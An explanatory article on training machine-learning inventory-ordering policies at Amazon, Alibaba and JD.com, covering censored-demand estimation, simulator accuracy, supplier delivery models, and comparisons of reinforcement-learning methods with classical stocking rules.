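At Alibaba, Xie and colleagues estimate demand for a sold-out product by extrapolating from when it ran out. They don't publish the formula, but a simple version would divide the units sold by the share of daily sales the product usually makes by that time. If a product usually makes 60 percent of its daily sales by 3 p.m., and today it ran out at 3 p.m. after selling 60 units, estimated demand is 100 units. This requires a good estimate of how sales are spread over the day. Dingdong's weekday sales peak at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., so assuming a constant rate of sales would give poor results. The estimate is also less reliable when a product runs out early, because it is then based on only a few sales.

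Xie and colleagues take the policy's success after deployment as a sign that the extrapolation was appropriate. This is fairly weak evidence, because a policy can beat the one it replaces even if its demand estimates are biased, particularly if the old system had the same bias.

Without such clues, statistics can recover only part of the missing information. A shop that never stocks more than 100 units records the same sales whether demand on its busiest days is 110 or 300. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) analysed this case for the one-period newsvendor problem in *What is the Value of Censored Data?* One rule they studied used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for incomplete observations, such as survival times in medical research. If past stock was always too low, the rule's worst-case performance stopped improving after a few dozen observations, because more records of the same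 kind add no information about demand above those stock levels.

A little data from well-stocked periods helps a great deal. In a dataset of 50 observations, replacing one with an observation taken when stock was high enough to reveal all demand reduced the worst-case excess cost by about 23.5 percent, and replacing five reduced it by about 61 percent. These are worst cases over all possible demand distributions, so a typical product would gain less. Still, a retailer about to build a simulator might do better to overstock a sample of products for a few weeks than to refine its imputation model.

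### How imputation errors carry over

Madeka and colleagues prove a bound on how far errors in the filled-in data can distort a policy's estimated value. The gap between the true and estimated reward per product is at most the number of periods, times the range between the best and worst possible rewards in one period, times the sum of two errors. The first, imputation error, is the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the missing values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second, sampling error, comes from having a limited number of products. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number and grows only slowly with the number of policies compared.

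With 80,000 products and a million candidate policies, the sampling error is about 0.01 at 95 percent confidence. Quadrupling the number of products would halve the sampling error but leave an imputation error of 0.05 unchanged, because a wrong assumption about missing customers would be just as wrong for the added products. The bound multiplies these errors by the full range of conceivable outcomes, which is far wider than the difference between two sensible policies, so it is too loose to guarantee a saving of a few percent. It is mainly useful for showing which error more data will reduce.

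The proof also assumes that products are independent samples, but a warm winter or a pandemic affects thousands of them at once. Adding more products to two years of data doesn't increase the number of Decembers it covers.

### Suppliers who deliver short, late or in parts

So far the simulated supplier has delivered every order in full, an assumption Madeka and colleagues also made. They set no minimum or maximum order size. They drew lead times from a forecast because there is no record of how long delivery would have taken in weeks when nothing was ordered.

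Errors like these can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose demand is 100 units a week, and one policy always orders 100 while another always orders 125. If the supplier delivers in full, the second policy accumulates unwanted stock. If the supplier ships only 80 percent of each order, the first policy loses 20 sales a week and the second meets demand exactly. So a simulator that wrongly assumes short deliveries makes overbuying look better than it is, and the opposite error makes it look worse. Madeka and colleagues warn that a policy that always buys more may score higher only because it holds more buffer stock when deliveries fall short. They recommend continually checking the simulator against reality.

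Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, replaced the simple supplier with a more realistic one. An order may arrive in several shipments, and the supplier can't send more than it has:

units arriving after j weeks = min(order, supplier's available stock) × share that arrives after j weeks

If a retailer orders 100 units from a supplier that has only 80, and half of those arrive after one week and half after three, each delivery contains 40 units. An order for 200 would bring the same deliveries, but a simulator that had recorded only "80 percent delivered" would predict 160 units. The order may also change before it reaches the supplier. For instance, a separate program may round it up to a full case or to the supplier's minimum, so the retailer can receive more than the policy chose.

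Data on the supplier's available stock are also censored, because the retailer learns how much the supplier had only when an order falls short. Andaz and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on past orders for 250,000 products to generate plausible deliveries for any order size. The network predicted nearly full delivery of some products at every order size, while for others it predicted that the delivered share would fall as orders grew.

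They then tested two learned policies in a simulator with these deliveries, on a scale where a base-stock policy scores 100. A policy trained with simple lead times scored 109.6, and one trained with the realistic deliveries scored 117.8. The second policy had an advantage because it was tested in the simulator it was trained in, so the gap illustrates how much a wrong delivery model can hurt performance but doesn't predict the gain in a real warehouse. On later data, actual cumulative deliveries were 6 to 15 percent above the network's predictions. In a real trial, however, the network's errors were about the same for products under the learned policy as for those under the old one, so changing the policy did not make its predictions noticeably worse.

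Alibaba instead trained with a fixed lead time. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained this way may keep too little stock if real lead times are highly random. In their experience, though, a simpler model improves training enough to outweigh the loss of realism. Neither company has published a test of both approaches on real orders, and which one works better may well depend on how reliable the suppliers are.

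Order size can also change the purchase price. If a supplier discounts large orders, the recorded unit cost reflects the quantity the retailer bought, so a replay with larger orders overstates their cost. Another possible error is to count unfilled orders as stock on the way, because the policy would then wait for goods that nobody had shipped. Barati and Hu therefore count only filled orders.

### When the stock itself changes demand

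Replay normally runs each product separately, as if no other product used the warehouse. But if a new policy moves thousands of orders into the same week before a holiday, trucks will queue at the unloading docks and goods will reach the shelves late. The recorded lead times come from a year without this congestion, so replaying them doesn't show the delay. For this reason, Eisenach and colleagues tested their storage prices on artificial capacity limits.

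*Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a deeper difficulty, caused by the location of stock. A retailer has ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles, and four customers in Los Angeles place orders. The retailer ships all four units across the country at high cost. If it had kept five units in each city, it could have served these customers locally. The records contain only the first case, so a model trained on them has no examples of the second. JD.com's simulator avoids part of this problem by counting a sale as lost whenever the region's own warehouses are empty, even if other regions have stock.

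Location also affects demand, since fewer people buy when delivery is slow. Savorgnan and colleagues extend the page-view correction to cover this. Suppose 4 percent of visitors buy when offered five-day delivery, and 6 percent when offered next-day delivery. Of 10,000 past visitors offered five-day delivery, 400 bought. In a replay with next-day delivery, these 400 still buy, because a faster option shouldn't put anyone off. Each of the other 9,600 now buys with probability 0.02/0.96, or about 2.1 percent, which adds 200 sales on average and brings the expected total to 600. Reusing each visitor's actual choice keeps the replay close to what happened, whereas drawing all 10,000 decisions again would add random noise.

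A year-long randomised deployment at Amazon directly tested how far real demand violates exogeneity. If orders don't affect demand, products that the learned policy managed should have had the same demand as the rest. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues found no clear difference in prices or purchase costs, but small, statistically significant differences in demand and lead times, so the assumption held approximately. Both policies in the test aimed to keep products available, so the result provides little evidence about a policy that lets them run out often.

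### Customers who remember

A shop that repeatedly disappoints its customers may lose them for good. Barati and Hu include this effect in gym-invmgmt as an optional "goodwill" factor, which multiplies average demand in the next period. The factor falls by 10 percent after a period with any unmet demand and rises by 1 percent after any other period, within limits of 0.2 and 2.0.

One stockout thus undoes more than ten good periods. Ten good periods multiply goodwill by 1.01¹⁰, about 1.105, which is slightly less than the 1.111 needed to make up for a fall of 10 percent. To find the service level at which goodwill holds steady, let ρ be the share of periods without a stockout. Goodwill changes by multiplication, so the logarithms of the changes must balance:

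ρ × ln(1.01) = (1 − ρ) × ln(1/0.90)

ρ = 0.1054/(0.1054 + 0.00995) ≈ 0.914

Service must therefore succeed in at least about 91.4 percent of periods. Below that, goodwill drifts towards its floor.

In the earlier newsvendor example, the best policy covered demand in 90 percent of periods. Under this goodwill rule, nine periods without a stockout and one with a stockout multiply demand by 1.01⁹ × 0.90, or about 0.984, so demand falls by about 15 percent over 100 periods. The decline slows if the policy keeps its old stock level, because stockouts become less frequent, but a policy that lowers stock to match the forecast will keep running out in one period in ten. A replay of past demand would leave out this effect, so 90 percent would still look like the best choice.

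The threshold depends on numbers that Barati and Hu chose for a stress test and did not estimate from real customers. If goodwill recovered by 2 percent per period instead of 1, the threshold would be about 84 percent. The rule also treats disappointing one customer the same as disappointing a thousand. But it is plausible that customers lose trust faster than they regain it, and a firm can check this by tracking what customers buy after they encounter a stockout.

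### Simulated orders against real ones

Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues compared Amazon's simulator with two real deployments, the randomised one with about 20,000 products and a later one with about 100,000 over three months. They gave the simulator the actual demand, prices and lead times, and reset its stock to the real levels every week. Even so, its estimate of the total volume arriving at the warehouses was wrong by an average of 13.2 percent in the first deployment and 11.8 percent in the second.

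For the first deployment, they also compared simulated and real values for individual products week by week. In the table, a slope of 1 means the simulated values have the right scale, and a fit of 1 means they match the real ones perfectly. The last column comes from runs without the weekly reset.

| Quantity | Slope, weekly reset | Fit, weekly reset | Fit, no reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
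| Stock | 0.90–0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Arrivals | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Orders | 0.70–0.71 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Simulated sales match real sales well partly because the simulator received the real demand, and most sales equal demand. The match is much poorer for orders and arrivals, which the policy controls. One plausible reason is that the simulator leaves out the adjustments other Amazon systems make to an order after the policy proposes it, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause. The last column matters most for training, which runs for many weeks without a reset. Over such runs, the simulator still tracks stock and sales fairly well but gives little information about when a particular product's deliveries will arrive.

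A simulator with errors of this size can still be useful. The same researchers trained two models to forecast arriving volume, one on simulated orders under the new policy and the other on real records of earlier policies. In the second deployment, one-week forecasts were wrong by an average of 12.7 percent for the model trained on simulated orders and 25.6 percent for the model trained on real records. In the first deployment, the errors were much closer, at 13.3 and 15.0 percent.

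## Training the ordering policy

At Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com, the learned policy is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters and changes them a little at a time, each time in a direction that should raise the reward. The methods differ mainly in how they find that direction.

### Gradients through the simulator

Amazon's method, DirectBackprop, uses the simulator's equations to compute the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters. Maggiar and colleagues note that it is also called hindsight differentiable policy optimisation.

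The base-stock policy from the previous section has a single parameter, its target, so it gives a simple example of training. This example uses the same four-week replay but adds a holding charge of 0.50 for each unit left at the end of a week. With a target of 240, the product sells out in week 4. Raising the target by one unit adds one unit to the order in week 1 and leaves the later orders unchanged. The extra unit costs 6 to buy and 1 to hold at the end of weeks 2 and 3, then sells for 10, so the total rises by 3. With a target of 260, the extra unit is still unsold after week 4, and the total falls by 1.50. Training therefore raises a target of 240, lowers a target of 260, and settles at about 250.

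A neural network has far more parameters, but the calculation is the same. In outline, the algorithm that Madeka and colleagues give is:

1. Pick a random batch of products and set each one's starting stock.
2. Replay each product's history. In every period, compute the order, update the stock, and add the discounted reward to a running total.
3. Work backwards through the replay with the chain rule to find how a small change in each parameter would change the total.
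4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the average total, and repeat.

Madeka and colleagues prove that gradients from single replays average out to the gradient of the expected reward, as long as the order changes smoothly enough with the policy's parameters. These gradients also contain little noise, because the calculation compares two slightly different policies facing the same demand.

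The method needs complete demand histories and a simulator with differentiable equations, and it fails where those equations jump. If every order carries a fixed charge of 200, changing an order from 50 units to 51 doesn't change the charge, so the gradient doesn't reflect the 200 that would be saved by skipping the order. Rounding to whole units causes a similar problem, since a small change in the proposed order usually leaves the rounded order the same. Helm and colleagues handle rounding with a "straight-through" gradient, which rounds the order in the simulation but ignores the rounding when working backwards. This approximation works well for rounding because the error is at most a unit or so, but a fixed charge is harder to smooth over.

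### Learning a value function: DDPG

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) doesn't need the simulator's equations. It trains an actor network, μ, which is the policy, and a critic network, Q, which estimates the total future reward from placing order a in state s. Because the critic is a formula, the program can calculate whether a slightly larger order would raise the critic's estimate, and adjust the actor accordingly.

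*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced DDPG in 2015, explains why the actor is necessary. Older methods learned only the values and searched for the best action at every step, which is too slow when the action can be any number. The steps below follow the equations in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a study of underwater robots:

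1. Place orders with the current actor plus some random noise, and store each step as a record (s, a, r, s′) of state, order, reward and next state.
2. Draw a random batch of stored records and compute a target for each: y = r + γ × Q′(s′, μ′(s′)).
3. Adjust the critic to reduce the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)².
4. Adjust the actor so that its orders move in the direction in which Q rises.
5. Move Q′ and μ′, which are delayed copies of the critic and the actor, a small fraction τ of the way towards the originals, and repeat.

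Suppose an order earns 300 this period, the delayed critic estimates the next state's value at 2,000, and γ is 0.99. The target is 300 + 0.99 × 2,000 = 2,280. If the critic predicted 2,200, step 3 raises that prediction toward 2,280. The delayed copies change slowly because the critic learns from targets that depend on its own estimates, and training becomes unstable if those targets move too quickly.

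DDPG can reuse old records, including those of orders placed by a different policy. But it needs a separate score for each order, so Alibaba had to approximate turnover time order by order. It also requires continuous actions, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*. Alibaba treats order quantities as continuous during training, although real orders are whole units.

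Its typical failure starts when the critic overestimates the value of an order. Suppose the stored records contain no orders above 300 units for some product, and the critic values an order of 900 at 2,600 when the true value is 1,500. The actor will move towards 900 because the estimate is highest there. The error also enters the targets for earlier states and raises their estimates. gym-pybullet-mobilerobot's *Twin Delayed DDPG*, another documentation page, describes this kind of overestimation as a common cause of failure in DDPG. The variant it presents trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. In a simulator, the bad orders eventually produce records of poor results, which the critic can use to correct itself, but training may have gone badly wrong by then.

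### Reinforcing good orders: PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy that orders partly at random. For a given state, the network might output a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the program draws the order from that distribution. PPO then raises the probability of orders that turn out better than expected.

1. Run the current policy, draw orders at random, and record the probability of each.
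2. Estimate each order's advantage, A, which is how much better the outcome was than a learned value function predicted.
3. Change the parameters to increase the average of min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A), where ρ is the new probability of the order divided by its old probability.
4. Collect fresh runs with the new policy, and repeat.

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that without this limit the objective would lead to excessively large policy changes. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 50, making the order 20 percent more likely raises the objective from 50 to 60. Making it 50 percent more likely still gives 60, so the further increase gains nothing. If the advantage is −50 and the order has become 50 percent more likely, the minimum is −75 rather than the clipped −60, so the objective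 still pushes the probability back down.

PPO only needs to run the policy and observe rewards, but learning from rewards alone makes its updates noisy. Suppose the policy orders 110 units instead of 100 just before a week of strong demand. The reward is high mostly because of the demand, but PPO still makes the order of 110 more likely. The luck averages out over enough runs. DirectBackprop avoids most of the noise because it calculates what the extra ten units contributed to the reward with demand held fixed. PPO also has to keep collecting new runs, since the formula in step 3 is reliable only while the new policy is close to the one that generated the data.

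### Why tuning is the practical obstacle

Each method has hyperparameters, which are settings that training doesn't adjust. They include the size of each parameter change, the number of records in a batch, the fraction τ in DDPG and the clipping range ε in PPO. Xie and colleagues report that DDPG and PPO each have at least ten hyperparameters that may need adjusting, and that good values differ between datasets. In experiments on artificial data, they searched over ten settings for each of these methods and at most five for the differentiable simulator. The simulator's results were much less sensitive to the choice.

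Engineers can't tell whether a hyperparameter setting is good until a training run has finished. At Alibaba, one DDPG run takes about 24 hours. Trying three values for each of ten hyperparameters would take 59,049 runs, or about 160 years if done one after another. Engineers therefore use search programs that choose each trial based on earlier results, but even these need a fair number of trials.

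The random seed makes the search harder. It determines the network's starting parameters and the random draws during training, so the same settings can produce a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next. A configuration that ranks first among fifty may have done so by luck. For the artificial data, Xie and colleagues tried 50 configurations, reran the best five with five seeds each, and chose the one with the best median performance. At 24 hours per run, the same 75-run procedure would take 75 days in sequence, while Alibaba aims to retrain its policy every month and a half. Running the trials in parallel takes less time but multiplies the computing bill.

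Because of this burden, Alibaba kept much of its product range on the older predict-then-optimise system. The earlier version of its reinforcement learning system trained separate models for different groups of products, and each group needed its own tuning. That took a dedicated team of algorithm scientists, whereas engineers and one or two scientists could maintain the predict-then-optimise system.

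### Building inventory theory into the output

DeepStock reduces the tuning problem by changing what the network's output means. In the plain version, the output is the order. Xie and colleagues tested two alternatives and their combination, where I is the list of stock on hand and on the way, tot(I) is its sum, and x is everything else known about the product:

target level: order = max(μ(I, x) − tot(I), 0)

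coefficients: order = μ(I, x) · feat(x)

both: order = max(μ(I, x) · feat(x) − tot(I), 0)

In the first formula, the network outputs a base-stock target, and the program subtracts the stock the firm already has or has ordered. In the formulas with feat(x), the network outputs five coefficients, one each for short- and long-term past demand, short- and long-term forecast demand, and the constant 1. The program multiplies each coefficient by its quantity and adds the results.

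Suppose these five features are 100, 90, 120, 110 and 1, and the network's coefficients are 0.5, 0, 3, 1 and 10. The weighted sum is 50 + 0 + 360 + 110 + 10 = 530. If 450 units are in stock or on order, the combined formula gives an order of 80. For a product that sells a hundred times as much, the same coefficients give a target of 52,010. One network can therefore serve both products without learning the difference in scale from scratch. Amazon handles scale more simply by multiplying the network's output by the product's average recent demand.

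Subtracting the existing stock makes the network's task easier. In the running example with a target of 557, a plain network has to learn to order 157 when the inventory position is 400 and 57 when it is 500. With the target-level formula, the correct output is always 557. The formula also limits the damage from an untrained network's mistakes. If a plain network orders 150 units each period when demand is 100, stock grows without limit, whereas a target that is 150 units too high adds 150 unwanted units only once.

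This also speeds up the critic's learning in DDPG. Because stock stays near the target, training covers a narrower range of states and visits each one more often. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, the critic's error was consistently lower with the target-level formula than without it over the first 10,000 steps.

The formulas don't exclude any ordering policy, because the network's input is the full state, including all the stock. For any policy g(I, x) that never orders a negative amount, the network can output g(I, x) + tot(I) as its target, and the program then subtracts tot(I) and orders exactly g(I, x). If the network outputs coefficients instead, it can set the first four to zero and the constant term to g(I, x). The combined formula can also reproduce any such policy.

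The form of the network's output affects which policies are easy to learn. Constant ordering, which is close to optimal under lost sales with very long lead times, is simple for a network that outputs order quantities directly. A network that outputs a target stock level has to learn to add back the stock that the program subtracts. Madeka and colleagues had Amazon's network output order quantities directly because base-stock policies are known to be suboptimal with lost sales and random lead times. Alibaba's lead times in the offline test were typically five or seven days, so a target level was probably a reasonable starting point. Other researchers, including Maggiar and colleagues, leave the output unchanged and add a penalty for orders that break known rules.

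### Tests on artificial data

Xie and colleagues first compared the methods on small problems where they could compute or approximate the optimal policy. Orders were placed every two days and arrived one day later, and customers waited when stock ran out. Each unit short cost nine times as much as each unit left over. They used half of the product histories for training and half for choosing hyperparameters. The table shows the cost above the optimum on new data, first for the plain output and then for the target level.

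| Demand and number of histories | DDPG | PPO | Differentiable simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from day to day, 20 | 8.9% → 7.9% | 5.0% → 3.4% | 44.6% → 26.4% |
| Correlated, 20 | 12.7% → 7.5% | 19.4% → 10.7% | 7.1% → 6.6% |
| Correlated, 10 | 15.1% → 8.3% | 16.8% → 10.9% | 9.5% → 9.7% |

The target level helped in eight of the nine cases. On independent demand, it also cut the number of configurations DDPG had to try before it beat the differentiable simulator from 17 to 11, and the number for PPO from 32 to 7.

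No method was best throughout. With correlated demand and only ten histories, the simulator method had the lowest cost when all the networks output plain orders, but DDPG did better than it when they used target levels. With target levels, the simulator method still beat DDPG on the histories used to choose hyperparameters but did worse on new ones, a sign of overfitting, which means learning the accidents of a small dataset. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the method directly minimising the total cost of each training history. DDPG learns from individual steps, so it can apply what it learns on one day to others.

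They then varied the amount of data, using the simulator method with target levels and drawing demand from the same distribution every day. With five products and about 130 days of history, the policy cost 8.3 percent more than the optimum. With ten products the excess was 3.3 percent, and with twenty it was 1.8 percent. Longer histories also helped, but less reliably. Small samples could be misleading. In one five-product case, the policy appeared to cost 37 percent less than the true optimum on the tuning data but cost 15 percent more on new data.

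These results support the claim that the simulator method needs many separate product histories. They are weaker evidence that DDPG makes better use of long ones, because Xie and colleagues didn't run DDPG in the last experiment. Overfitting may not fully explain the 44.6 percent in the table. The method did almost as badly on the tuning data in that case, so it may have had trouble finding a good policy at all.

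### Alibaba's offline test

In one routine test, Alibaba trained ordering policies on 50,000 product histories from July to September 2024 and used 5,000 others to guide tuning. It then tested the policies on 5,000 histories from February to April 2025. Each history covered 90 days, with 190 features per product and day. Alibaba ran ten hyperparameter trials in sequence for every version.

The table compares each version with DDPG using both structures, the version Alibaba later deployed. Positive numbers mean worse results than that version. The last column combines the two measures, counting one point as about two days, as Alibaba did in training.

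| Method and output | Stockout rate (points) | Turnover time (days) | Combined (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, plain | +10.10 | +6.13 | +26.3 |
| DDPG, target level | +6.03 | +6.46 | +18.5 |
| DDPG, coefficients | +4.41 | −0.41 | +8.4 |
| DDPG, both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator, plain | +2.10 | −1.25 | +3.0 |
| Simulator, target level | +2.18 | −2.81 | +1.6 |
| Simulator, coefficients | +1.74 | +3.80 | +7.3 |
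| Simulator, both | +1.91 | +0.23 | +4.1 |

The share of days on which products were out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher with plain DDPG than with structured DDPG, even though plain DDPG held more stock. This is a large difference for two versions that can represent the same policies. It reflects what each version achieved in ten trials, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search might narrow it. But a firm that has to retrain regularly may not have time for many more than ten trials.

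The structures helped the simulator method much less. Target levels improved its combined score by about 1.4 days, but using coefficients, alone or with target levels, worsened it. The advice to build inventory theory into the network is therefore well supported for DDPG, but how much it helps depends on the training method.

The best DDPG version's lead over the best simulator version is also fairly small, at 1.6 days on the combined score. Xie and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between seeds in this test, so retraining might change the ranking. The simulator method had 50,000 training histories, so it is unlikely to have lost because it had too few products to learn from. Xie and colleagues say the reasons may differ from those in the artificial experiments.

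Amazon's results point the other way, but Madeka and colleagues compared DirectBackprop with three other learning methods that did not include DDPG or PPO. DirectBackprop earned the most from two of the three starting stock levels. From the third, actual historical stock, it came second to augmented random search, which tries small random changes to the parameters and moves in the directions that score better. DirectBackprop was also easier to set up because it could use raw data scaled only by recent demand, while the other methods needed standardised inputs. Alibaba has stopped testing PPO at scale because it generally did worse than DDPG, although PPO had the lowest cost on independent demand in the artificial tests.

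### JD.com's pretraining

*ORPR* describes how JD.com trains its ordering policy. JD.com first trains a network to imitate the decisions of an operations-research model, then applies reinforcement learning to that network instead of a random one.

The operations-research model chooses how many days of demand an order should cover for each product category. Measuring orders in days puts products with very different sales on the same scale, much as Alibaba's coefficients do. A simulator replays past demand for every candidate number of days and records the stock value and lost sales. An optimisation program then picks one number per category to minimise total stock while keeping total lost sales below a limit.

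Suppose each of two categories can order for 7 or 14 days:

| Category and cover | Stock value | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| A, 7 days | 100 | 30 |
| A, 14 days | 180 | 10 |
| B, 7 days | 60 | 25 |
| B, 14 days | 150 | 15 |

If total lost sales may not exceed 40, the cheapest choice is 14 days for A and 7 for B, which gives 240 in stock and 35 in lost sales. The extra stock goes to A, where it prevents more lost sales. JD.com searches for the limit that makes simulated turnover match its real turnover. The training examples therefore reproduce its managers' existing balance between stock and service, whether or not it is the most profitable.

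In pretraining, one part of the network first learns to forecast sales, for which JD.com has abundant data. The engineers then freeze that part and train a decision part on the model's choices, which are scarcer. Finally, they train the whole network on those choices.

A network trained to imitate decisions made in hindsight can learn to order the wrong amount. Suppose demand is 80 or 120 with equal probability. The hindsight decision is to order 80 half of the time and 120 the other half. If the network's inputs don't distinguish the two cases, training it to minimise squared error will teach it to order 100. But if a missing unit costs nine times as much as a leftover one, the right order is 120. Madeka and colleagues make this objection to an earlier JD.com method, arguing that hindsight decisions leave out the effect of uncertainty. The newer method probably has less of this problem,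 because it uses a single number of days for each category over a whole planning period, which includes both good and bad weeks.

Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the network with a method called RLOO, short for "reinforce leave-one-out", which comes from work on language models:

1. For each state, draw several possible decisions from the current policy.
2. Score each decision by how close it is to the reference decision and how it performs in the simulator, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy.
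3. Compare each score with the average score of the other decisions for the same state.
4. Make decisions with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, and repeat.

The simulator part of the score is +1 if a decision improves on the reference in both turnover and lost sales, −1 if it is worse in both, and 0 otherwise. A decision's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other decisions. If four decisions score 1, 0, 0 and −1, the best has an advantage of 4/3, the worst has −4/3, and the middle two have 0. This comparison replaces the critic, so there is no learned value function for the policy to exploit. The whole model has about 0.93 million parameters, while Alibaba's networks have up to billions.

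The benefit of the reinforcement stage is less clear. In a simulation of a major sales promotion, the pretrained network alone reduced total cost by 10.0 percent compared with JD.com's existing system, and after fine-tuning the reduction was 9.9 percent. The reference decisions came mostly from ordinary periods, so fine-tuning made the policy slightly too cautious about stocking up. JD.com then fine-tuned the policy again on a small set of decisions by human experts, which increased the total cost reduction to 11.2 percent. The reduction in stockout costs grew from 14.0 to 17.6 percent, while the reduction in holding costs shrank from 3.7 to 1.5 percent.

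## Learned policies against classical rules in simulation

A reported saving depends heavily on which rule the learned policy is compared with. In one test case from 2018, a learned policy cost 3 percent less than a base-stock policy but 5 percent more than a capped base-stock policy, which is the same rule with a maximum order size.

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2018) tested asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) on lost sales, dual sourcing and a supply network. A3C is an older method related to PPO that trains several copies of the policy in parallel. Like PPO, it uses a learned value function to evaluate orders, but it lacks PPO's clipping, so a single update can change the policy drastically.

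### Small problems with a known optimum

In the lost-sales tests, demand averaged 5 units per period, a leftover unit cost 1, and a lost sale cost 4 or 9. Lead times were two, three or four periods. Dynamic programming can solve problems this small, so the researchers could measure how far each policy's cost was above the lowest possible cost.

| Policy | Cost above the optimum in six cases |
|---|---|
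| Constant order | 11.4–68.6% |
| Base-stock | 3.8–9.9% |
| A3C | 3.0–6.7% |
| Rule that looks two periods ahead | 0.2–1.9% |
| Capped base-stock | 0.2–1.5% |

A3C beat the plain base-stock policy in five of the six cases but lost to the capped version in all six. To tune A3C, Gijsbrechts and colleagues tried about 250 hyperparameter settings per case, each taking about 24 hours of processor time. The simple rules had one to three parameters, which took seconds or minutes to tune. Some A3C runs produced policies that never ordered anything, and others produced policies that piled up stock without limit.

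At the longest lead times, up to ten periods, A3C beat every rule in the test. The researchers found that its orders alternated between 4 and 5 units. The constant-order rule is limited to the same whole number every period. Ordering 5 matches mean demand and lets stock build up, while ordering 4 loses a fifth of sales. So the researchers wrote a new rule that orders 4 or 5 at random in the right proportion, and it did as well as A3C without needing a neural network.

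In dual sourcing, A3C came within about 2 percent of the optimal cost, but capped dual index, a rule that limits the regular order, did better in every case. The network tests reused two problems from Van Roy and colleagues, each with one warehouse and ten stores. A3C's policies cost about 9 and 12 percent less than the best fixed targets, savings similar to those Van Roy and colleagues reported in 1997, but without hand-picked inputs. The optimal cost of these networks is unknown, and fixed targets were the only classical rule tested on them.

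A method designed for inventory problems did much better on lost sales. Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Controlled Learning for Inventory Control*, start from a base-stock policy and improve it in three rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for 100 periods to reach a starting state. Many copies of this process run in parallel.
2. Try every possible order in that state, follow the current policy for the next 40 periods, and record the total cost. Repeat this with many random demand sequences.
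3. Place the order with the lowest average cost, move on to the next state, and return to step 2 until the copies have collected 5,000 states between them.
4. Train a neural network to pick the cheapest order in each state. This network is the policy for the next round.

The method tests every order it compares in a state on the same demand sequences, so the random variation in demand that makes PPO's updates noisy cancels out. After each batch of simulations, it drops the worse half of the candidate orders and uses its remaining simulations on the better half.

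The network's policy cost at most 0.1 percent more than the optimum in the small lost-sales cases. In the larger cases, with lead times of six to ten periods, it cost 6.2 percent less than base-stock on average, while the best simple rule cost 5.4 percent less than base-stock. The network therefore beat that rule by slightly under 1 percent. Without the shared demand sequences and the halving, the same simulation budget produced policies that cost 2.8 percent more than base-stock in the larger cases.

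Even the full method had higher costs than the capped base-stock rule in three cases with a lead time of ten. In one of these, the network cost 14.22 per period and the rule cost 13.71. Training on 20,000 states instead of 5,000 reduced the network's cost to 13.48.

Computing cost is no longer much of an obstacle on problems like these. Temizöz and colleagues used the same hyperparameters throughout, and a typical case took 100 to 300 seconds on a processor with 128 threads. At the cloud price that Gijsbrechts and colleagues paid, such a case would cost roughly 12 to 35 cents, while each of Gijsbrechts and colleagues' A3C cases cost about 200 dollars.

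Training policies with gradients through a simulator is also fast for lost-sales problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) reports policies within 1 percent of the optimum in under 70 seconds in all but one case. For the same inventory position, these policies tend to order less when less stock is on the shelf, which is the right response in the earlier example of the two warehouses.

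Good averages can hide failed training runs. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (Li, Cheng and Han, 2026) tested several methods on dual sourcing, with a penalty of 495 per period for each waiting customer. PPO and two other established methods each had some runs that ended with very high costs. The paper's own method, trained from scratch, had no such runs on any seed tested. However, it compares possible orders by simulating 1,000 periods ahead in a model, and the study's equal budgets did not count this extra simulation, only interactions with the test environment.

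### Amazon's backtest

Madeka and colleagues compared policies on real demand histories, using the 80,000 products and the replay simulator described earlier. The test covered the 19 weeks after the training data and ended in August 2019, so it included no Christmas season.

The maximum score, 100, is the reward of an "oracle" that knows all future demand, prices, costs and lead times, so no real policy could reach it. Each policy started with no stock, with Amazon's actual stock, or with the stock that a newsvendor policy would have left.

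| Policy | Empty shelves | Actual stock | Newsvendor stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-period ("myopic") rule | 13.6 | 52.1 | 56.5 |
| Newsvendor | 29.3 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Rescaled newsvendor | 47.4 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 41.1 | 67.1 | 70.5 |
| A3C | 41.6 | 67.8 | 71.2 |
| Augmented random search | 55.9 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| DirectBackprop | 58.4 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

With newsvendor starting stock, DirectBackprop earned 79.3, which is 21 percent more than the newsvendor rule's 65.5 (the text of the paper gives 23 percent). It earned only about 7 percent more than the rescaled newsvendor rule, which earned 74.3.

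The rescaling divides the newsvendor target by the product's expected lead time and multiplies the result by 2.5, the median lead time in weeks across all products. For a product with a target of 600 and an expected lead time of five weeks, this gives 300. Madeka and colleagues introduced the change because an ordinary target is calculated as if customers will wait during the lead time, so the retailer buys too much. This adjustment alone, with the same multiplier for 80,000 products, closed between 62 and 76 percent of the gap between the newsvendor rule and DirectBackprop, depending on the starting stock.

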